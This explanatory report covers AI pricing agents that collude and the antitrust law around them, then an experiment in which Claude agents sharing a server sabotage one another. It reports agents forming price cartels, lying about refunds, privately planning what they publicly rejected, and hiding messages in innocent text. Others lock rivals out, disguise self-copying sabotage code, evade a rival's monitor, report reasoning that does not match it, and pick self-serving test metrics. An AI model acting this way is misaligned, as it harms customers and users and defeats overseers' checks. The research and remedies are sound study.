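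Some evidence also comes from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu as part of the empirical support for concern about pricing algorithms. They also report that Adams and co-authors found that markups, the difference between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That doesn't prove collusion, because software may also raise profits by predicting demand better, and firms whose markups were already growing may have been more likely to buy it.

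Language models come already trained, so the old objection about training time doesn't apply to them. Companies have also started to use them for pricing. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

### Two agents that never spoke

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The firms sold slightly different products, so a lower price attracted more customers but not all of them. In each round, an agent saw both firms' prices for the past 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer.

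Each unit costs the firms 1. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about 34 a round if both charge 1.93 and 22 if both charge 1.47. A firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.93 can earn at most 41 for one round. Collusion therefore pays if d is at least (41 − 34)/(41 − 22), or roughly 0.4, compared with 0.5 for two sellers of identical products.

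The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both told the agent that its top priority was long-run profit. The first, the profit prompt, added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second, the undercutting prompt, suggested trying aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

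Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the profit prompt. Agents given that prompt together earned nearly as much as a single owner would have. In some runs they charged more than a single owner would, which reduces profit, so part of the overpricing may have been a mistake.

To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, the researchers searched the agents' notes. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are noticeable for one sentence, since the gap between the competitive price and the single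 owner's price is only about 0.45. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions.

The evidence that agents punished one another is weaker. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was only about 0.01 lower on average. Even if the rival kept its price down, the response would grow to only about 0.02. In the textbook model, rivals would drop to the competitive price at once. This average may hide a harsh response to a few large cuts, but the agents may also have expected a price war that would never have come.

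Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when demand was uneven, when the firms used different pricing algorithms, and when agents were told to discount the future. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The market was still simple, with a fixed cost that both firms could rely on.

### When collusion breaks down

The result can depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, which was cheaper to run. With the profit prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the price a single owner would set in about 5%. With the undercutting prompt, 29% of runs ended above the competitive level, and the average price was below that level.

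These runs also show why matching prices are poor evidence of collusion. In Garra's results, the two firms' prices usually stayed close together whether they were high or low. Agents with the undercutting prompt responded about twice as strongly to a rival's last price as agents with the profit prompt did, yet they charged less. Someone looking only at how closely prices tracked each other would have suspected the wrong group. But the prices levelled off early, so these estimates may mostly reflect agents that had stopped changing their prices.

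The way a company connects a model to a market can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a market with identical products, where undercutting is most tempting. In one version, modelled on work by Fish and colleagues, each agent received the raw history of both firms' prices and chose one price every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In another version, each agent received a summary of past results and updated its plan only every 25 rounds. The plan assigned a probability to each possible price, and software used those probabilities to draw prices at random. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices.

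The second version probably works against collusion because an agent that tries a high price while its rival charges less makes no sales, so it is less likely to choose a high price next time. An agent that sees the full history can recognise that its rival is also holding out for a high price, and can then wait. But the two versions differ in several ways, so it is unclear which change matters most.

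Prices can stay high even when competing agents have different designs. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that saw the full price history with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The first set a very high price, and the second learned to price just below it and take the sales. Occasionally the first agent cut its price briefly to win customers, then returned to the high price. Both firms' prices could stay above cost even though they never matched. The researchers avoid calling any of this collusion because of the word's legal meaning.

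Companies also have a reason to adopt language models that is unrelated to collusion. Against most older learning programs, the models earned more because they adapted faster, often by undercutting a rival that was still experimenting. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned.

Agents can coordinate on more than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, a set-up known as Cournot competition. They divided the products between them, much as one of Anthropic's agents later proposed dividing niches.

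### Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in the experiments so far had little to do except set prices or quantities. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Customers there almost always buy the cheapest option, so the competition resembles Bertrand's model.

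Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Its successor Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also did so. Andon Labs also caught these models lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, and says that the new model "did not show the same misaligned behaviors" in Vending-Bench. Anthropic's explanation does not mention price-fixing.

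The testers' account, published the same day, was less favourable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that Opus 4.8 no longer lied or tried to control competitors, but reports that it still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. In one run, the model reasoned that the simulation's rules did not forbid price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price, the punishment that holds a cartel together in the textbook model.

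Removing the training did not end collusion, and it may not have caused the reduction either. Opus 4.8 may have differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and Anthropic reports no comparison of the same model with and without the training.

Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader than Opus 4.7. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the next setting down, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971. Anthropic attributes the drop to weaker negotiation and more losses to scammers. Andon Labs suspects that the highest setting hurt Opus 4.8's results because the model wrote so much that it kept having to compress its memory.

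Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Even if the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten with so few runs.

In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. A single agent that refuses can undercut the others, so one GPT-5.5 seller might do a lot to protect customers. Despite its attempts to collude, Fable 5 finished behind both other models.

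Fable 5's public statements did not reliably predict its behaviour. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered a pricing agreement that it could present as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which the model rejected a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A company that checked only its agent's outgoing emails would have missed this plan.

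The cartels were often unstable. In July, the Arena matched Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed explains that the agents knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because each used a human pseudonym. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. It finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Opus 5 also broke truces.

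These results don't show how often the same models would fix prices in a real business. The test rewards only money, and the models often realised that they were in a simulation. That may have made them more willing to collude, since no real customers would suffer, but it also sometimes made them more careful. In one run, Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices with a competitor because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs observes that the model seemed to refuse out of concern about punishment, whereas earlier Claude models had more often given ethical reasons. If so, agents may behave worse when they expect nobody to check.

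### What reduced collusion

Cutting off communication didn't stop Anthropic's agents from matching prices, and the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without ever exchanging a message. Asking the model is no safeguard either, since ChatGPT replied that it would not lead a user into collusion when Fish and colleagues asked.

Garra compared three other remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a hidden penalty, which worked like an expected fine:

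Profit the agent sees = actual profit − (probability of detection × accumulated overcharge)

The probability rose with the average market price, and the overcharge grew as long as a firm charged more than the competitive price. The agents never learned the rule and saw only their profits fall. The third remedy was to add another seller that set random prices around the old competitive level.

The table gives the results over the last 50 rounds. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a single owner would charge.

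| | Index, profit prompt | Runs above competitive price | Index, undercutting prompt | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The warning more than halved the index for agents with the profit prompt, but six of their seven runs still ended above the competitive price. For agents with the undercutting prompt, the number of runs ending above that price rose from two to four. The warning may have had a small opposite effect on these agents, but a change that small could easily be chance.

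The penalty worked better. With the profit prompt, prices ended only about 2.5% above the competitive level, and by then the penalty was taking less than 5% of profit. But whoever sets the penalty has to know the competitive price. Garra could calculate this from the demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it from incomplete data. The experiment also didn't test agents that knew about the penalty and could look for ways around it.

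Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but part of it was ordinary competition. A new seller takes customers from the others and lowers the competitive price, here from 1.47 to about 1.38. The index in the table already accounts for this change, and prices still fell below the new competitive level. Garra points out that prices this low may not be a sensible target. Adding a real competitor to a market on demand is also hard.

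These results come from one model and seven runs per condition, so they are a guide to what to test next. The hidden penalty affects what the agent learns from its own profits, as does the summarised history that led agents to compete in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues. A company can change what its own agent sees without waiting for a regulator, but the mixed pairings suggest that this may not be enough if its rivals use a different design.

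Testing a pricing agent costs little compared with the risk. Garra's full set of experiments cost roughly $100 in model fees. For a similar amount, a company could run its agent against copies of itself and against other models in a simulated market with a known competitive price. The test should use the same prompt, data format and update schedule that the company plans to use with real customers, since changing these can alter the result.

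## Who is liable when agents fix prices

A court cannot fine an AI agent or order it to pay damages. Those penalties fall on companies, and sometimes on the people who run them. When a company's agent keeps prices high, whether the company has broken the law depends mainly on how the price came about, not on how high it is.

### Agreements and independent decisions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, all of which require at least two parties. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which businesses knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never reach a full agreement. Neither provision bans a high price in itself.

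In the earlier example, five sellers each pay 10 for a product and charge 15. If their managers agree on 15 by email, a US court would treat that as illegal price fixing without asking whether it harmed customers. If each seller charges 15 only because it expects the others to match any cut, the sellers haven't agreed on anything, so section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply.

The two cases can look identical from outside, so much depends on the evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. EU law also lets a business adapt to what its rivals do, but is stricter about contact between them. Rivals that tell each other their confidential pricing plans can breach Article 101 even if nobody promises anything.

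These rules apply only between separate businesses. A retailer whose twenty agents agree on a price for its own shops has not formed a cartel. But the rules could apply to a company that sets prices for several independent clients, because those clients may compete with one another.

### Agents that message one another

In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on price floors. If agents working for competing companies did this, their messages would be strong evidence of an unlawful agreement in the US and the EU. The companies might reply that no employee wrote, read or approved the messages.

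European regulators largely reject that defence. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under a firm's control, and hold the firm liable for what the algorithm does. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. That guidance concerns consumer law, but the CMA has no obvious reason to be more lenient about cartels.

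US courts hold companies liable when employees fix prices as part of their work. They appear not to have decided whether companies are also liable when an AI agent colludes without being told to. A criminal case would be harder to win than a civil one, because prosecutors would have to prove intent.

A company may also be at risk if its agent reads a rival's proposal and does not respond. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the collusion, unless they showed otherwise, such as by objecting to the message or reporting it. It is unclear whether a company counts as knowing of a message that only its AI agent has read.

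### Agents that match public prices

When Anthropic removed the private channel, its agents matched one another's prices through a public listings board. Companies whose agents did this would probably not violate section 1 or Article 101 if each company chose its agent independently and the agent reacted only to prices that any customer could see.

The US Justice Department made a similar distinction in its settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts the software's use of landlords' nonpublic data and defines public data as information readily accessible to the general public, such as an asking price on a website or listing service. The settlement binds only RealPage, but it suggests that the department was less worried about software that reads rivals' advertisements than about software that uses their nonpublic data.

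The risk is greater if only sellers can see the listings, or if agents use them to send signals. For example, an agent could list a product at an odd price for one minute to propose that price to the others. In *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post for businesses, the CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information directly learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Blocking private messages may therefore not stop agents from communicating.

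The CMA can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies if coordination is harming competition, without having to establish whether the companies reached any understanding. Its power to fine companies for collusion, by contrast, depends on an agreement or concerted practice.

### Rivals that use the same supplier

Rivals can also collude through a common supplier without contacting one another. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the supplier as the hub and its arrangement with each rival as a spoke. US courts have usually also required a "rim", an agreement among the rivals themselves. A court may infer that agreement if each rival joined knowing the others would too.

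The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes two alleged violations of section 1 of the Sherman Act in its case against Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 US apartments. The first is that Willow Bridge and its competitors gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, which RealPage's software used to recommend rents to all of them. The second is that each landlord, by adopting the software, agreed with RealPage to align its pricing with its competitors'. The second allegation relies on each landlord's agreement with RealPage and on the claim that the landlords understood the likely effect, so it doesn't require any landlord to have spoken to another.

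Competitors do not fit this pattern merely by using the same language model. Two shops that use Claude through separate accounts may well charge similar prices, because copies of one model tend to make similar choices. But similar prices are not an agreement, and neither shop's confidential data reaches the other. The risk is much greater if both shops use a pricing service that combines its customers' data or trains its agent on that data.

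The RealPage settlement restricts both uses. With narrow exceptions, the software may not use nonpublic data from other owners' properties while it runs. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.

Willow Bridge's proposed settlement is stricter. According to the Justice Department, it would bar the company from using any outside pricing product whose algorithm was trained on data other than the company's own. Read literally, the ban would exclude almost any general-purpose language model, since these models are trained on text by millions of people. A court might read it more narrowly, because the settlement's purpose is to keep competitors' sensitive data out of pricing.

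The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it. The supplier of the recommendation can be liable too. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that in March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, but this was not a finding that they had.

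### How the RealPage cases stand

Only part of the RealPage rent-pricing litigation is over, although the title of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests that all of it is. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on the allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue.

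Each renter's payment will depend partly on an estimated overcharge of 2% to 13%, which varies by local market. Legal fees and other approved deductions leave about $222 million for renters before administrative costs.

The federal government's case against RealPage has ended. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025 that required no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, as Fortune reported. A judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Besides the limits on data, the settlement forbids RealPage to discourage landlords from rejecting its recommendations. If the software caps how far a recommended rent can rise in a day, it must apply the same cap to decreases.

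Several states are still pursuing claims against RealPage. In September, they asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement had made those claims moot (Monterose, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, 2026). Some landlords have settled with states separately, including LivCor, which agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

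These settlements didn't establish whether the landlords broke the law, so they are weak precedents for cases about AI agents. They are better evidence of what the Justice Department considers unlawful and of what a dispute can cost.

### Laws written for pricing algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The definition doesn't distinguish public from confidential data. If two shops rent the same pricing agent, the agent could therefore meet the definition even if it reads only public listings.

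Using a common pricing algorithm isn't illegal by itself. A company violates AB 325 if it uses or distributes one as part of a conspiracy, or if it coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. The law doesn't define coercion, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) warned that this creates uncertainty. If each company builds its own pricing agent, AB 325's rules on common algorithms don't apply, but ordinary antitrust law does.

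An analysis on Mondaq suggests that AB 325 may not make much new conduct illegal, because it still requires conspiracy or coercion. However, the law makes it easier to bring a case. A plaintiff suing under California's antitrust law needs to show that a conspiracy is plausible, but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A plaintiff who gets past this stage can demand internal documents, which for an AI agent would probably include its messages and notes.

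New York's law, A1417B, covers only rental housing, so it would not apply to shops whose agents fix the price of groceries. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that combines data from several landlords.

There is little official guidance on AI agents outside the UK. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the European Commission has confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing, but that there are no EU infringement decisions yet. US agencies appear to have issued no guidance specifically on pricing by AI agents, so companies have to infer the agencies' position from cases like RealPage. The UK's CMA says agents could, in theory, learn to coordinate without human instruction, and has told businesses to prepare for that risk.

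### Whether the law covers too little or too much

Some critics think the law covers too little because agents can keep prices high without communicating. This harms customers as much as a secret agreement would, yet it may be legal. The gap mattered less when people set prices, because it is hard for several managers to coordinate without talking. Experiments by Fish and colleagues suggest that agents may coordinate this way much more easily.

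A law against matching prices would also catch ordinary competition. To tell collusion from competition, a court would have to establish what the competitive price was and why each agent charged more. But a regulator can order a company to remove rivals' prices from its agent's inputs, which is more practical than ordering a manager to forget them.

The opposite worry is that companies will be liable for collusion they neither intended nor knew about. A columnist in Mint wrote nine years ago that the law was unprepared for algorithms that collude on their own. He now thinks existing doctrine can deal with AI agents but may reach too far. A small shop that rents a popular pricing agent may be unable to find out what data the supplier used. An earlier draft of California's AB 325 included a "knows or should know" test, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators left it out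 of the final law.

Both views can be right because they concern different situations. The law probably misses agents that match public prices, and it could punish a company for messages that no employee read. Punishing the company seems less unfair when it could easily have read the messages. It is harder to justify if the agents hid what the messages meant, or if a supplier misled the company about its data.

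### What a company can do

Keeping pricing agents away from competitors' channels and confidential data is the measure with the clearest official support. The CMA tells businesses not to share sensitive information with rivals, directly or through a consultant or software. Willow Bridge's proposed settlement would ban the company from disclosing, seeking or using such information to set rents, whether by email, text message or shared document. A company whose agents must negotiate with other firms can assign negotiation and pricing to separate agents that share no memory.

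A company that rents a pricing agent should also ask what data the supplier uses to train the agent and to run it. If Willow Bridge uses an outside product, its settlement with the Justice Department requires it to have the supplier certify that the product meets the settlement's limits, or to accept a monitor. Companies that haven't settled aren't bound by such terms, but they could ask their suppliers for the same assurance.

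To help show that its agent acted independently, a company can keep records of the agent's instructions, the data it received, its messages and the reasons it gave for each price. The CMA says businesses may need to audit their data and statistical methods. Willow Bridge must carry out annual compliance audits and let the government inspect the code of its own pricing software. Neither authority appears to have asked companies in general to keep an agent's messages or reasoning. Such records could also help a plaintiff, but without them a company may struggle to explain why its prices matched a competitor's.

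No authority appears to have endorsed testing agents in simulated markets. The CMA comes closest by suggesting stress-testing prompt wording and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard, since a warning in the prompt reduced overpricing in Garra's experiment but didn't eliminate it. Testing in a simulated market would show whether the instructions work, but a good result wouldn't protect a company whose agent later colluded with real competitors.

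If a company discovers that its agent has colluded, it has a reason to report the collusion quickly. UK companies that break competition law risk fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. The CMA's leniency policy now covers exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and the CMA offers informants up to £250,000.

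## How disagreements between agents become conflicts over permissions

Pricing agents do harm when they cooperate at customers' expense, but agents that share a computer can do harm by fighting each other. The first agent to block the others from logging in may win.

A computer's permissions determine which files each user account may change and which running programs it may stop. An ordinary account usually controls only its own files and programs. An account with root access, or full administrative rights, controls everything on the machine, including the other accounts. If three agents all have root access, any one of them can lock out the other two, which is called access revocation.

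### Three agents and one server

Anthropic created this situation in one of its August 2026 experiments. It started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told them all to migrate the same Python backend on a fourth machine to another language. A backend is the part of a service that runs on a server and answers requests from apps and browsers. One agent had orders to rewrite the backend in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Nobody told the agents about one another, and all three had administrative rights on the shared machine. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

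The orders conflict only at deployment. Three agents can write three versions of a service in separate folders without interfering with each other, but the service normally runs one version at a time. When an agent deploys its version, it replaces the one that was running.

The following simplified example shows why an agent might then do more than redeploy. Suppose the agents deploy at random moments and each version runs until the next deployment. Over a long period:

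Share of time an agent's version runs = its deployments per hour / all deployments per hour

If all three agents deploy twice an hour, each version runs a third of the time. If one agent starts a program that deploys its version 60 times an hour, that version runs 60/64 of the time, or 94%. Once the other two do the same, each version again runs a third of the time, but the service restarts about three times a minute.

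Agents that flood a job queue face the same trap, but an agent with root access can escape it by locking out the other two. It then gets all the machine time and they get none, so each agent has a reason to revoke the others' access before they revoke its own.

### From lost work to revoked access

At first, an agent in this experiment can detect only that something has replaced its work. The cause could be an attacker, a faulty program or another agent with different instructions. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose.

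The agents shared a model, so they probably reached this conclusion in much the same way. Each then took steps to protect its own version, which gave the other two more reason to be suspicious. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defences look to its neighbour like preparations for an attack.

The sabotage grew more aggressive over time. Agents wrote programs that searched for their rivals' running programs and repeatedly stopped them. Some of the code copied itself, so deleting one copy did not get rid of it. Agents disguised some of it as something harmless or as another agent's work. Such programs keep running after the agent that wrote them has changed its mind, so ending the conflict also requires finding and deleting them.

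*When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells automated code checks, points out that a reviewer can't rely on the name attached to a change if agents disguise their code as a rival's. The reviewer has to examine the code itself.

In many runs, one agent ended the contest by locking the others' accounts or removing their administrative rights. A Mythos Preview agent considering this step called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless series of deployments that would leave the service unusable. The part of its reasoning that Anthropic published doesn't mention the safer option of stopping its deployments and telling its user that someone else was changing the server.

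### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent settled the conflict by revoking the others' access. It ended by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all the agents agreed on how to end the conflict. The remaining runs reached no settlement within four hours.

| Model | Ended by force | Ended in a truce | Time to settle |
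|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 61% (Hyrax) | No figure | Many runs never settled |
| Opus 4.6 | 60% (Hyrax) | No figure | Many runs never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | No figure | No figure | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | No figure | No figure | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | About 2% at most | 98% (Anthropic) | Mostly within two hours |

All the percentages come from a chart. In its written description of the chart, Anthropic gives the 98% for Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs, and says that most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled. Hyrax appears to have read the 61% and 60% off the chart. Both figures fit Anthropic's description, but they warrant some caution because Hyrax's blog post also credits Anthropic with a statistic that it had earlier attributed to the UK AI Security Institute.

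With 120 runs per model, a share near 60% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the table shows no real difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. If Hyrax's figures are right, the two models together had about 145 runs that ended by force and 95 that ended another way, including dozens that never settled.

The gap between these models and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. But the outcome labels record only how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, later restored their access and then agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. Anthropic does not say how many such runs there were, but it says that Mythos-class models "often" lock out other agents before they resolve the conflict productively.

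For a company, the lockout may matter more than the eventual apology, because if an agent shuts two colleagues out of a live server for an hour, work stops for that hour. A second measure, the share of runs in which any agent revoked another's access, would capture these lockouts. The 98% figure doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would look only a little better than Sonnet 4.6 by that measure, or still much better.

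A quick settlement is also an ambiguous sign. It is good if the agents talked early, but a conflict can also end quickly because one agent is skilled at locking out its rivals. Runs on Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while runs on the older models often failed to settle in four.

Passivity has a similar problem. When two agents give up, the run looks calm, but the most persistent agent gets its way, and the other two users may not find out why their work never appeared.

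### What the agents agreed to

The agents had no forum or private channel, so they left messages in the project itself. In many of the truces, they wrote apologies in text files or in the notes that accompany saved changes to code. They deleted their sabotage programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

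These truces began when an agent recognised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Continuing to fight after that makes little sense, because good programming can't make both orders achievable and a person has to change one of them.

A run therefore ends best when the agents ask for a human, because all three users can then learn that their orders clash, and someone with authority over the server can decide which to follow. But Anthropic does not say how many truces included such a request or whether anyone answered. It also counts as a truce any other arrangement that all three agents accept, including one that leaves people out.

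Many agents left written apologies, so Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs was too sweeping when he said in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that the agents didn't report their malicious actions to operators afterwards. But users may never see an apology left in a project file.

An agent's account of a conflict may also be incomplete. Hyrax cites an April 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether Claude models would continue sabotage already under way. In 65% of the runs in which Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it reported. Those tests were staged too, and the figure describes one model on a different task, so it doesn't apply directly to truces.

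### A contest that favoured its proposer

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents chose a language without asking anyone by agreeing to compare the backend's performance in each language and keep the best-performing version. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and let the Rust agent take over the codebase.

The proposal was less neutral than it looked. The Rust agent had reasoned in private that Rust would probably win such a contest, and it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but still favour Rust. In its reasoning, it also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a measure for the result it will give.

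Rust usually does well on speed and memory use because its programs run directly on the processor and don't need a background system to clear unused memory. A company choosing a language normally also considers other things, such as whether its staff can maintain the code. The table below uses invented scores out of 10 to show how much the choice of measures can matter.

| | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
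|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Memory use | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Fit with staff's skills | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ease of later changes | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Rust wins on the first two measures with 18 points, against 14 for Go and 8 for TypeScript. TypeScript wins on the last two with 17 points, against 13 for Go and 7 for Rust. If all four measures count equally, Go wins with 27 points, against 25 each for Rust and TypeScript. The agent that chooses the measures can therefore decide which language wins, even if every test is accurate and nobody cheats.

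Negotiators often propose terms that suit them, and the Rust agent was trying to do what its user had asked. The Go and TypeScript agents could have insisted on other measures. But the Rust agent's conduct was worse than ordinary bargaining because it tried to hide why it preferred these measures. Researchers could read its reasoning, but the other agents could not.

The contest benefits the owner of the server, who gets a working backend in one language. That is much better than four hours of sabotage. The user who asked for Rust gets it. The other two users lose, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* treats this as the central failure of the truce.

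That criticism needs qualifying, because only one version could run and any decision would have disappointed two of the three users. If a manager had chosen Rust after the same tests, the Go and TypeScript users would still have lost, but they could have objected, asked for other measures or pointed out a requirement that the agents had no information about. A user who tells an agent to rewrite a program in Go has not given it permission to agree to another language.

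The blog post therefore distinguishes whether agents reached an agreement from whether the result was still what the user wanted. More capable agents may be better at reaching agreements but no better at following their instructions. If the three users belonged to different companies, two of them might have a serious complaint against whoever supplied their agents.

The contest would have been useful if the agents had stopped before acting on the result, because a manager would want to see the measured performance of all three versions before choosing one.

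How readily the losers gave way is also worrying. Anderson argues that it is now important to ask how easily an agent will abandon its own task for one that a group assigns. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work as subagents is part of why they deferred to other agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The same willingness to go along with a group can end a fight over a server or draw an agent into an attack. Training agents simply to be more agreeable would therefore reduce such fights but might increase collusion.

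### Why the agents escalated

Anthropic suspects that two things determine whether agents can resolve a conflict by themselves. One is whether a model considers what other agents want and foresees how they will react. Anthropic says the worst behaviour in the experiment occurred because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this.

Some evidence supports this view. Those two models had the most runs that ended by force or never settled, and the successful truces began when agents recognised one another's motives. However, the agents had some idea of what their rivals were thinking. One Opus 4.6 agent planned how to mislead another agent's monitoring program, which required a fairly good idea of how that program would respond. It thought of its rival as an opponent to outwit, and apparently not as a colleague with a job to do.

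Recognising the others as colleagues was not enough either. The Mythos Preview agent that considered revoking access kept considering it after noting that it might harm "real colleagues". In its conclusion, Anthropic makes the related point that the models understand in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this without prompting.

Anthropic's other explanation is that companies want agents to overcome obstacles without constantly asking for help, so that they can finish longer tasks. But when the obstacle is another agent with legitimate orders, the same persistence leads to sabotage. Anthropic also wants agents to stop and defer to a human when appropriate, and it treats how to balance persistence with deference as an open question.

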